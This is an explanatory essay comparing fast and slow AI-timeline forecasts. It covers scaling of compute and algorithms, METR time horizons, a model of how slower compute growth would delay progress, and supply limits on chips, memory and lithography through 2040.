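# Will AI transform the world within years, or will progress stall? The two forecasts and what each means for planning

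## The two forecasts and the terms needed to compare them

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a specific level of ability or have a specific effect on the world. They matter most to people whose work takes years to produce results. The likely value of a long degree or a new research field depends on whether AI takes over research in 2027 or in 2045, and as of late 2026, serious forecasters defend both dates.

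The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, is at the early end of the forecasts. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below even, but thinks it is clearly a mistake to rule out superintelligence in 2027.

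At the late end, Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expected about 20 years to pass before AI could do all the work people now do remotely. He added that economists such as William Nordhaus allow for more than a century. Erdil wrote in April 2025, before a year and a half of rapid advances, so his forecast does not account for the latest models. Newer doubts tend to concern how AI progress is measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can finish.

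In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd argues that the computing power and research effort behind recent progress cannot keep growing at today's pace much beyond 2030. He concludes that either AI will become able to sustain its own progress by about then, as in the early forecast, or progress will slow, as in the late one.

### What the forecasts are about

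Forecasters disagree partly because their dates refer to different events. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen such events, including when a system with particular abilities arrives, when humans stop being involved in AI research, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. The philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples in *Broad Timelines*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because people generally want their plans to produce results before the upheaval, which would disrupt anything that matures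 later.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. The exact threshold varies by source. OpenAI's definition, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is less demanding in one respect, since "most" is weaker than "almost all", but arguably more demanding in another, since much valuable work is physical. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing models already qualify as AGI. Ord would set the threshold higher, but he accepts that whether they qualify is now debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from the valley and prepare for, though once inside it they cannot say exactly when they entered.

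AGI and transformative AI need not arrive together. Ordinary businesses might take years to adopt a general system before it changed very much, while a system that excelled only at AI research might change a great deal.

A *stall* is a marked and lasting slowdown in the growth of AI capabilities before transformative AI arrives. Models still improve during a stall, and companies keep finding uses for them.

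Erdil's forecasts show how far a date can move with the threshold. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a digest of a discussion he took part in, his median for the full automation of remote work was about 2045, meaning he thought that date as likely to be too early as too late. His median for growth of more than 5% a year in the US economy was 2055 to 2060.

The AI Futures Project uses a series of AI milestones ordered by capability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the lowest, the *automated coder*, as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The highest milestone, *top-expert-dominating AI*, beats the best human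 experts at virtually every task. In November 2026 the group thought the superhuman researcher was likely to arrive in 2027 but gave only about even odds of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. A headline saying that these forecasters "expect 2027" is therefore accurate for the superhuman researcher but too strong for top-expert-dominating AI.

Forecasters can agree on a threshold and still disagree about when AI will reach it. In a 2023 discussion published as *AI Timelines*, three forecasters estimated how long it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Daniel Kokotajlo said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

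They also differ on how one development leads to the next. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the early forecast into separate claims. On this forecast, AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, which starts a *research feedback loop* in which AI speeds up AI research and the research produces better AI. The loop will quickly yield systems far more capable than any human. Those systems will then transform the world in years, whereas electricity took decades.

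Some forecasters accept part of this and reject the rest. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously, but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. By contrast, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 that they doubted there would be a runaway acceleration in AI research but were convinced that explosive economic growth would come.

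### How developers build and improve models

A language model is a neural network, which is made of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers that turn an input into an output. In *pretraining*, developers feed the network text and have it predict the missing pieces. They compare each prediction with the real text and adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of pieces of text, and the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of general skill.

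*Training compute* is the number of calculations that go into training a model. It has grown more than fourfold a year since the modern era of neural networks began, because companies have spent more and bought faster chips that are better suited to the job. More compute allows a model to have more parameters and train on more data. By 2020, researchers had found that performance improves in a fairly regular way as compute grows, a relationship called a scaling law. On many tests, each tenfold increase in compute has brought roughly the same gain, so steady gains require compute to keep multiplying.

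*Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that give the same performance for less compute. 80,000 Hours puts the saving at tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. *Effective compute* is the amount of compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If companies use four times as much compute each year and each unit goes three times as far, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. GPT-4 (2023) used about 300,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-2 (2019), which is roughly five years of growth at that rate.

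The multiplication is a simplification because it treats better methods as if they helped every model equally. Erdil points out that most of the important innovations seem to work only at large scale. If so, algorithmic progress depends partly on growth in compute.

Pretraining alone produces an erratic model, because a network that predicts internet text will reproduce whatever the internet contains. Developers therefore add *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and they adjust it towards the attempts that score well. In the earlier form, human raters judged which answers were most helpful. In the newer form, used for problems with a known answer, the model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the result instead of a rater, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.

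Using reinforcement learning to train models on long chains of reasoning did not seem to work before 2023. When models make mistakes in single steps too often, long chains almost never reach the right answer, so there are almost no successes to reinforce. Once the underlying models became reliable enough, they improved quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and others cannot, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1, an existing model further trained with reinforcement learning, got 70% right and roughly matched the experts.

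The method suits *checkable tasks*, whose results someone can quickly and easily judge right or wrong, such as writing a proof or a program with tests. One of the main disagreements between the two camps is how far the skill carries over to other work.

Developers can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. This uses more *inference compute*, the compute spent when a model runs. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as its reasoning time increased a hundredfold. 80,000 Hours estimates that earlier models could make use of the equivalent of about a minute of human thinking, and o1 about an hour. The systems that later solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics produced over 100 billion tokens, or fragments of words, which 80,000 Hours equates to more than a thousand years of human thinking.

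The last of the four methods turns a model into an *agent*, a system that carries out a long series of actions towards a goal. Developers connect the model to software, called scaffolding, that gives it a memory and tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The model makes a plan and acts on it, the software feeds back the results, and the model revises the plan until the job is done.

Small gains in per-step reliability can greatly increase how often an agent completes a long task, because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task in about 12% of attempts (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it completes about 82%. A modest improvement can therefore make a nearly useless agent useful, and observers who judge progress by usefulness will see little change for a long time and then a jump.

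The usual measure of agents' ability is the *time horizon*, devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR establishes how long each task takes skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-2 managed tasks that take people a few seconds, and GPT-4 managed tasks that take a few minutes. By September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours. These times are how long the tasks take people, not how long the model runs. If the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%, the best models' horizon falls to about three hours. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nobody has established what horizon a model would need to replace a programmer, and Lifland and colleagues concede that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

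### How the debate reached this point

Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, "long timelines" meant a much longer wait than it does now, as Ord explains, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. At that time, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years and argued for preparing early. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years, if it came this century at all, and thought preparation premature. Many who defend long timelines now expect it in 10 or 20 years.

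Survey forecasts also moved earlier. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that machine learning researchers gave a date of 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 when it was repeated a year later. Erdil's estimate for remote work fell from 40 years in 2023 to about 20 by 2025. The early camp's forecasts have wavered more. Kokotajlo's dates moved later for a time, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

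AI continued to advance in 2024 and early 2025 despite claims that progress had stalled. Many observers said in 2024 that training ever-larger models was bringing diminishing returns. That December, *The Wall Street Journal* ran a story about delays to GPT-5 on the same day that OpenAI announced results for o3, the successor to o1. The new model solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best earlier model had managed about 2%. A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced much of o1's performance after spending only about $1 million on compute for reinforcement learning.

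Observers in 2024 were right that the growth of pretraining had slowed somewhat, but they mistook slower growth in one method for a slowdown in AI as a whole. Todd attributes the slower growth to companies finding a better use for their compute. Pretraining still improved results when they returned to it, and a larger pretraining run is the leading explanation for the unusually strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model.

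OpenAI called 2025 "the year of agents", and by December many people were mocking the phrase. That October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

Todd thinks new methods have kept progress going because researchers look for one when gains from an old one start to slow, and recently they have found one every year or two. But the record is short, and some of the speed after 2024 came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning. It took up a tiny share of training compute at the time, so companies could expand it much faster than their total compute. Now that it takes up the majority, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

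Todd first published his argument in March 2025, soon after the reasoning models appeared, and revised it in October 2026. Looking back that month, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that all four methods had kept working as he expected and that his numbers for the pace of progress had been too low. The 2025 version offered two futures, transformation by about 2030 or a slowdown. The revision has three:

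- **Fast:** AI capable of transforming the world arrives within the next few years, possibly as soon as 2027.
- **Medium:** Transformative systems have not arrived by 2029 and progress begins to slow, but AI that can automate coding still comes in the early 2030s, and more general systems follow after anything from one year to ten.
- **Long:** AI becomes much better at clearly defined tasks but cannot do the ill-defined, drawn-out work that a transformation would require, and for decades the world looks fairly normal apart from a lot of automation.

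Only the long scenario is a full stall. The medium scenario includes a temporary slowdown, which someone in 2031 might find hard to distinguish from a stall.

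## Why fast growth in inputs points to early arrival or slower progress

Someone with no idea when AGI will arrive might give the next five years about the same chance as the five years after that. In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd argues in four steps that this is probably a mistake:

1. AI improves as developers use more compute and put more effort into research, so powerful AI is most likely to arrive while both are growing fastest.
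2. Both are growing faster than they can for long. The total compute available for training and running AI is tripling every year, and the research workforce is also expanding quickly. This can probably continue until 2028, but companies are likely to run short of chips, power and people soon afterwards.
3. When compute grows more slowly, algorithmic progress slows too, because researchers need compute to test new methods.
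4. The chance of reaching AGI in any given year is therefore high now, and it will fall substantially if AI that can push AI research forward has not arrived by about 2028 to 2032.

Construction time is one reason to expect slower growth in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a company can rent a small number of chips almost at once, but a very large data centre takes two to three years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five.

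On their own, these steps imply a slowdown. Todd ends up with two possible futures because AI could itself remove the limits, and he describes a race between AI's improvement and those limits. If models bring in enough revenue, companies can afford a round of training that they otherwise couldn't. If models become good enough at research, they can do the work that companies would otherwise lack human researchers for.

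He describes a large slowdown, but progress would not stop. If compute grew by about 50% a year instead of tripling, he estimates that two years' worth of progress at the recent pace would take three to five years. If the research workforce also grew more slowly, it would take five to seven. Even at the slowest rate, a decade would produce roughly as much progress as three years at the recent pace.

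People who doubt that AGI is close can accept this reasoning too, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel does. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032, and thought its inability to do so was holding it back badly. He still summed up AGI timelines as "this decade or bust". He expects the yearly chance of AGI to drop sharply after 2030, because he thinks training compute cannot keep up its growth of more than fourfold a year and researchers will by then have found most of the easy improvements in algorithms. If AGI comes later than his even-odds dates, he thinks the world could look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

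### Why the chance of a breakthrough should follow the inputs

Fast growth makes a breakthrough likely only if the amount needed is within reach, and nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, suggested a way to estimate the odds anyway. He reasoned that AGI surely needs more compute than it would take to match a fruit fly's brain for one minute, and is unlikely to need more than a brute-force rerun of evolution. Someone who knows nothing more might spread their belief roughly evenly across the many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between those limits. The chance of success in a given year then depends on how many orders of magnitude developers cover that year.

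The compute used in AI has grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since the early 1950s, and unusually fast in recent years. Shulman said that a little over half of that growth took the 58 years to 2010, and the rest had happened since. He expected the current expansion to cover about half of the remaining distance in roughly ten years, so he gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving during it.

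Suppose AGI requires up to ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and is equally likely to arrive in each of them. At twelvefold growth a year, effective compute covers slightly more than one order of magnitude annually, so each year has about an 11% chance of being the one in which AGI arrives. At a third of that speed, the chance is under 4%. At the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper computing that delivered at most 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, it is 1.5% or less.

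Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the same reasoning to the whole decade in "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He had once thought it unreasonable to put so much probability on the 2020s, because people too readily believe their own time is special. He changed his mind after concluding that uncertainty about what AGI requires should be spread over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years. He expected AI to advance by more than ten orders of magnitude this decade and far fewer in the decades after it, because much of the present growth comes from gains that companies can make only once, such as raising spending on a training cluster from a million dollars to a hundred billion, redesigning general-purpose chips for AI, and hiring most of the world's best technical talent.

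If belief is spread evenly over the range of inputs AGI might require, the chance of reaching it rises slightly each year it fails to appear, because less of the range remains. The yearly chance would therefore peak just before growth in inputs slows. This makes little difference to Todd's argument, because he expects the slowdown to begin within a few years.

A more serious objection is that compute may be a poor measure of the distance to AGI. If AGI needs several new ideas, each building on the one before, ten times as much compute might bring it only slightly closer. So might ten times as many researchers, if most of them refine existing methods. Useful new methods have arrived every year or two, but Todd notes that deeper advances, such as deep learning itself or the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), have come only about once a decade. Fast growth in inputs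 makes early AGI likely if the remaining advances are of the more frequent kind.

### A model of slower compute growth

Todd's estimates of the slowdown are rough. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived one from a mathematical model. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, and began with an equation for how it depends on compute:

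Y = F(AC)

Y is the time horizon in minutes, at a 50% success rate. C is training compute. A measures how efficiently the available algorithms use that compute, so AC is effective compute. F is the function that converts effective compute into a time horizon, and Whitfill and colleagues made almost no assumptions about its form.

A separate equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

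Here t is time, dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much adding experimental compute speeds up improvement. If λ were 0.5, for example, researchers would need four times as much experimental compute to double the rate of improvement. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Both exponents are greater than zero.

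Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As algorithms improve, A^β grows and lowers this rate, so algorithms can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if experimental compute keeps growing too. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and Anson Ho estimated that λ/β is about 0.95 for OpenAI, which means that algorithms improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows.

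If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Epsilon (ε) is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The 1 in the brackets represents the direct effect of training with more compute, and λ/β represents the indirect effect of better algorithms.

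From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If the equation is right, ε must have been constant too. The growth rate of the time horizon is then a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute, so if one halves, the other does too.

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount. Halving a growth rate of 3x a year therefore gives about 1.7x, the square root of three. A fall from 3x to 1.5x cuts growth by more than half, to 37% of its earlier rate. Two years' worth of progress at the old rate would then take 5.4 years, which is slightly above Todd's range for a slowdown in compute alone and within his range for a slowdown in both compute and workforce.

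### What the Llama and Qwen test supports

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family are trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If ε is constant, the logarithm of time horizon plotted against the logarithm of training compute should form a straight line with the same slope for both families.

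They had 30 data points, most of them inferred from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted a single slope to all the points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained about 91% of the variation (R² = 0.906).

The points levelled off somewhat among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues counted only the compute an efficiently designed training run would have needed for the same result, R² rose to 0.949. They estimated ε at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute lengthens the time horizon about 2.8 times if the methods do not change.

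This is modest evidence. Larger models in a family nearly always beat smaller ones, so a good fit is not very surprising, and the similar slopes are stronger evidence. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive, since it covers only two families and shows some sign of levelling off. A more important limitation for the forecast is that algorithms hardly vary within a family, so the comparison can test only how time horizon depends on training compute. It cannot test whether algorithmic progress would slow if researchers had less compute for experiments, and much of the predicted slowdown depends on that assumption.

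### How long the delays could be

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030. In that projection, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On these assumptions, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

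The delay is longer at 80% because models start further from the target. They reach easier milestones while compute is still growing fast, but cover more of the distance to harder ones after that growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which each extra unit of compute helps less than the last, as the levelling-off in their data might suggest. This increased the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

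In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models. If compute growth fell today from 3x to 1.5x a year, and growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, the doubling time would lengthen to about 9.8 months. Getting from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours, requires 6.2 doublings, which would then take about five years instead of just under two at the present pace.

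The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table compares the calculation above with two milder cases. The first assumes that algorithms keep improving about 3.5-fold a year, the current rate estimated by Whitfill and colleagues, whatever happens to compute. The second adds human researchers to the model as a source of algorithmic progress and assumes that their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff has.

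| Illustration: what drives algorithmic progress | Doubling time after the slowdown | Time from 27-hour to 2,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in compute, for comparison | 3.6 months | 1.9 years |
| Algorithms improve 3.5x a year regardless of compute | 5.1 months | 2.6 years |
| Compute and a growing number of researchers | 7.5 months | 3.9 years |
| Compute alone | 9.8 months | 5.0 years |

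Even the 3.5-fold estimate is very uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year.

The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size. If compute keeps growing at its present rate until the end of 2028, and the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models would succeed at work-year tasks half the time by about autumn 2028, before the slowdown began. In September 2026, the best models could complete tasks of about three hours with an 80% success rate. They would reach work-year tasks at that success rate around 2030, roughly a year later than without a slowdown. The published forecast has a much longer delay of seven years, mainly because the time horizon was growing more slowly when Whitfill and colleagues made the forecast, so more of the growth needed to reach work-year tasks fell after 2028.

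A slowdown might also take a while to become visible. In the model, compute affects progress immediately, but companies need time to install new chips, train on them and learn from the results. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) guessed that if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032. Forecasters could therefore spend two or three years wrongly believing that slower compute growth would not slow AI progress.

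The slow period could last about two decades. Nesov calculated that training compute might grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, mostly because companies were spending more each year. Once spending stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as computing got cheaper, about 1.4x a year, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Another commenter thought 1.56x a year, close to the 1.5x Todd uses, was more likely, partly because chip factories would continue to expand.

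### Where the model could be wrong

In the main version of the model, algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, so a shortage of researchers never slows it. Whitfill and colleagues adopted this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. Adding human researchers changes their result only a little. When compute growth halves and the workforce keeps expanding, time horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

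Leaving out AI researchers matters much more, because it excludes a research feedback loop from the model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to a world where the loop does not start. The model therefore supports Todd's claim that progress slows if AI cannot overcome the limits, but it is not evidence about how likely AI is to overcome them.

The model also relies on data that end in 2025, and the trend has since changed. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the time horizon doubled steadily every seven months, but 80,000 Hours finds that the pace quickened in 2024, and METR's latest doubling time is about half as long. If the horizon's growth rate were strictly proportional to that of compute, compute growth should have roughly doubled too, but the usual estimates show nothing close to that. If the current pace held, AI would be able to do one-month tasks in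 2027 rather than in 2033, as the model projected. The version with seven-year delays to one-week tasks looks especially doubtful, because a 27-hour time horizon is already two-thirds of a 40-hour week.

If the change came mainly from the one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, progress could slow even before growth in compute does. If it came from AI starting to speed up AI research, the feedback loop that the model excludes is already operating. The trend in time horizons is not enough on its own to tell which explanation is right.

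### One peak or two

Todd's argument does not produce a probability curve with one hump around 2029 and another decades later. People sometimes call forecasts like this "bifurcated", which suggests that shape.

Suppose transformative AI has a 15% chance of arriving in each of the next four years, if it has not already arrived, and a 4% chance in each year after that. The chance that it does not arrive in the first four years is 0.85^4, or about 52%, so the chance that it does is about 48%. The chance that it still has not arrived after another ten years is 0.52 × 0.96^10, or about 35%, so the chance that it arrives within fourteen years is about 65%.

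Seen from today, the chance that it arrives in a given year is 15% for the first year, 9% for the fourth, 2% for the fifth and 1.4% for the fourteenth. The curve has one early peak, a steep drop and a long tail. A constant chance of 7.3% a year would also give a 65% chance of arrival within fourteen years, but only 26% within the first four.

A curve like this makes the median unusually sensitive to small differences of opinion. A starting yearly chance of 15% puts the median in the sixth year. Starting at 18% moves it to the fourth year, and starting at 10% moves it to the eleventh. Two forecasters who largely agree about the next few years can therefore publish dates seven years apart. Aschenbrenner similarly wrote that people could reasonably disagree about the median, but that the single most likely year should be somewhere around late this decade.

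Patel called AGI timelines "very lognormal". A lognormal curve has one peak and a long right-hand tail. Todd acknowledges in a note to his 80,000 Hours article that describing a few scenarios is a simplification. He thinks AGI is probably less likely to arrive in the 2030s than in the next five years, and even less likely to arrive in the 2040s.

Todd's numbers imply a gentler decline in the yearly chance than the illustration does. He gives the fast scenario about 40%, the medium scenario (transformative AI before 2036) 30%, and everything else, including the long scenario, 30%, though he warns that these figures can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If the fast scenario covers the three years to the end of 2029, its 40% works out at about 16% a year. The medium scenario then takes half of the remaining probability over the next six years, or about 11% a year. On these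 figures, any steeper drop must come after 2035.

A second peak could appear if AGI needed several deep ideas in sequence. Suppose scaling up present methods has a 48% chance of succeeding within four years, as before, and that otherwise AGI needs three further ideas, each taking ten years on average to find. AGI would be very unlikely soon after the first four years, because researchers would rarely find all three ideas so quickly. The chance would then rise to a low, broad peak of around 1.4% a year about 20 years from now. Someone confident in this picture could fairly call their forecast bimodal. Anyone less sure about how many ideas are missing, or how long each would take, should spread the second peak over more years, until it is little more than a tail.

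Ord recommends a single wide distribution for a different reason. In his Forethought essay, he argues that well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates, whether early or late.

"Bifurcated" describes the scenarios used in planning better than it describes the forecast dates. Even if the dates form a continuous curve, a world in which AI is doing its own research differs greatly from one in which companies are waiting years for new chip factories. But planners who use only these two scenarios may wrongly treat the dates in between as unlikely. Todd gives a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive between about 2030 and 2035, which a plan that prepared only for 2028 and 2050 would miss.

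## Limits on chips, electricity, money and researchers

The slowdown that Todd predicts would not happen if companies could keep adding chips, power plants, funding and staff at today's pace well past 2030. The limits on chips are the best documented. Electricity supply looks easier to expand, though new plants take years to build. Money is the least predictable input, because investors can withdraw it within months.

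### Chips

The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, but more recent sales suggest somewhat slower growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's sales include its next generation of chips, Rubin. If new supply keeps growing 2.5x a year, the total stock will soon grow at that rate too. If growth then dropped to 1.5x, two years' worth of progress would take about 4.5 years under the proportional model in the previous section, compared with 5.4 years after a drop from 3x.

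The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the industry's because they have rented a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock grew 2.5x a year, they would need all of it by about mid-2029. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock.

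Production of AI chips has also grown faster than chip production as a whole, mostly by displacing phone chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all of the world's leading AI chips, used its most advanced capacity mainly for phone chips until recently. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI now uses about half of that capacity, so its share can double only once more.

That estimate depends on which factories count as the most advanced. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the combined output of recent 3- to 5-nanometre manufacturing processes in 2025. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) covers only TSMC's 3-nanometre process, to which all the main families of AI chips are moving, and puts AI's share at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Todd's "half" is therefore about right for the process that new AI chips use but much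 too high for advanced manufacturing in general. The older processes give the industry some room, since Nvidia still makes its current Blackwell chips on them, but they produce less efficient chips.

TSMC cannot add 3-nanometre capacity quickly, because it first has to build more cleanroom space to put the equipment in. Chiam and colleagues expect supply to fall short of demand for two years from March 2026. By the second quarter the company was processing 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, the silicon discs from which it cuts chips. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports that this still did not meet demand and that TSMC was planning to raise prices by up to 15%. The shortage also affected the rental market. The cost of renting AI chips had historically fallen about 30% a year, but in early 2026 it rose 30% in four months, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the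 start of an AI acceleration?*

Memory is the other shortage. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply. Manufacturers can make more by switching capacity from ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if shipments of phones, computers and other consumer devices fell 25%, the ordinary memory freed would equal nearly 80% of the high-bandwidth memory needed in 2026. But high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit, so the freed capacity could supply only about a quarter of the need. Chiam and colleagues expect shipments to fall less, by 10–15%.

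### The arithmetic behind 1.5x a year

The growth of computing power is the growth in the number of chips multiplied by the growth in what each chip can do. Todd's figures for the recent past are a doubling of spending on AI chips each year and a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency, which multiply to 3.2x. For the years from 2029 he uses 20% more chips and 30% better chips:

1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, or roughly 1.5x a year

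Both factors fall. The efficiency gain drops because about half of it has come from adapting chips to AI, for example by having them calculate with less precise numbers, and chip designers cannot keep repeating that. The remaining 30% is roughly the rate at which raw processing power improves.

The 20% comes from a limit on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the kind needed for the most advanced chips. It builds about 70 a year and may reach about 100 by 2030, according to *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a summary of an interview with the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel. If 100 new machines raise the world's capacity by 20%, about 500 must already be in use. The next 100 would add only 17%, so ASML would have to keep increasing production to hold growth at 20%.

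That limit applies to all advanced chips combined, so production of AI chips can grow faster until they have displaced most of the others. The limit is also high in absolute terms. Patel estimates that making a gigawatt of AI chips takes about 3.5 machines. If each machine can support that output every year, 100 new machines making only AI chips could add almost 29 gigawatts to yearly production. By comparison, all the AI chips running in the world in mid-2026 drew tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

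High enough revenue might loosen the limit further. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years, which is little compared with the trillions that AI might earn. Customers who cannot get enough chips from TSMC have begun turning to Samsung and Intel. Developers are also getting more out of each chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

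### Lead times and projections to 2040

Compute may grow more slowly even without a fixed ceiling, because bigger projects take longer. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Few investors will commit a trillion dollars before seeing what a hundred billion earns, so companies expand in steps, and each step takes longer than the last. The trend at the time would have given OpenAI a trillion dollars' worth of compute by about 2030, but allowing for longer lead times moved the date to about 2035.

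The first year of evidence shows no such slowdown among the leading companies. Epoch AI extended a trend in which OpenAI's compute grew 2.2x a year, but in November 2026 OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. Epoch AI also finds that the record size for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is only a weak test, because companies have not yet reached the scale that requires entirely new chip factories, which are the slowest step.

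In a 2025 podcast about the next 15 years, Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman proposed a rough rule based on lead times, in which the first tenfold expansion takes one year, the second two, the third three, and so on. The table applies this rule from 2025.

| Compute relative to 2025 | Year reached | Yearly growth during this step |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2026 | 10x |
| 100x | 2028 | 3.2x |
| 1,000x | 2031 | 2.2x |
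| 10,000x | 2035 | 1.8x |
| 100,000x | 2040 | 1.6x |

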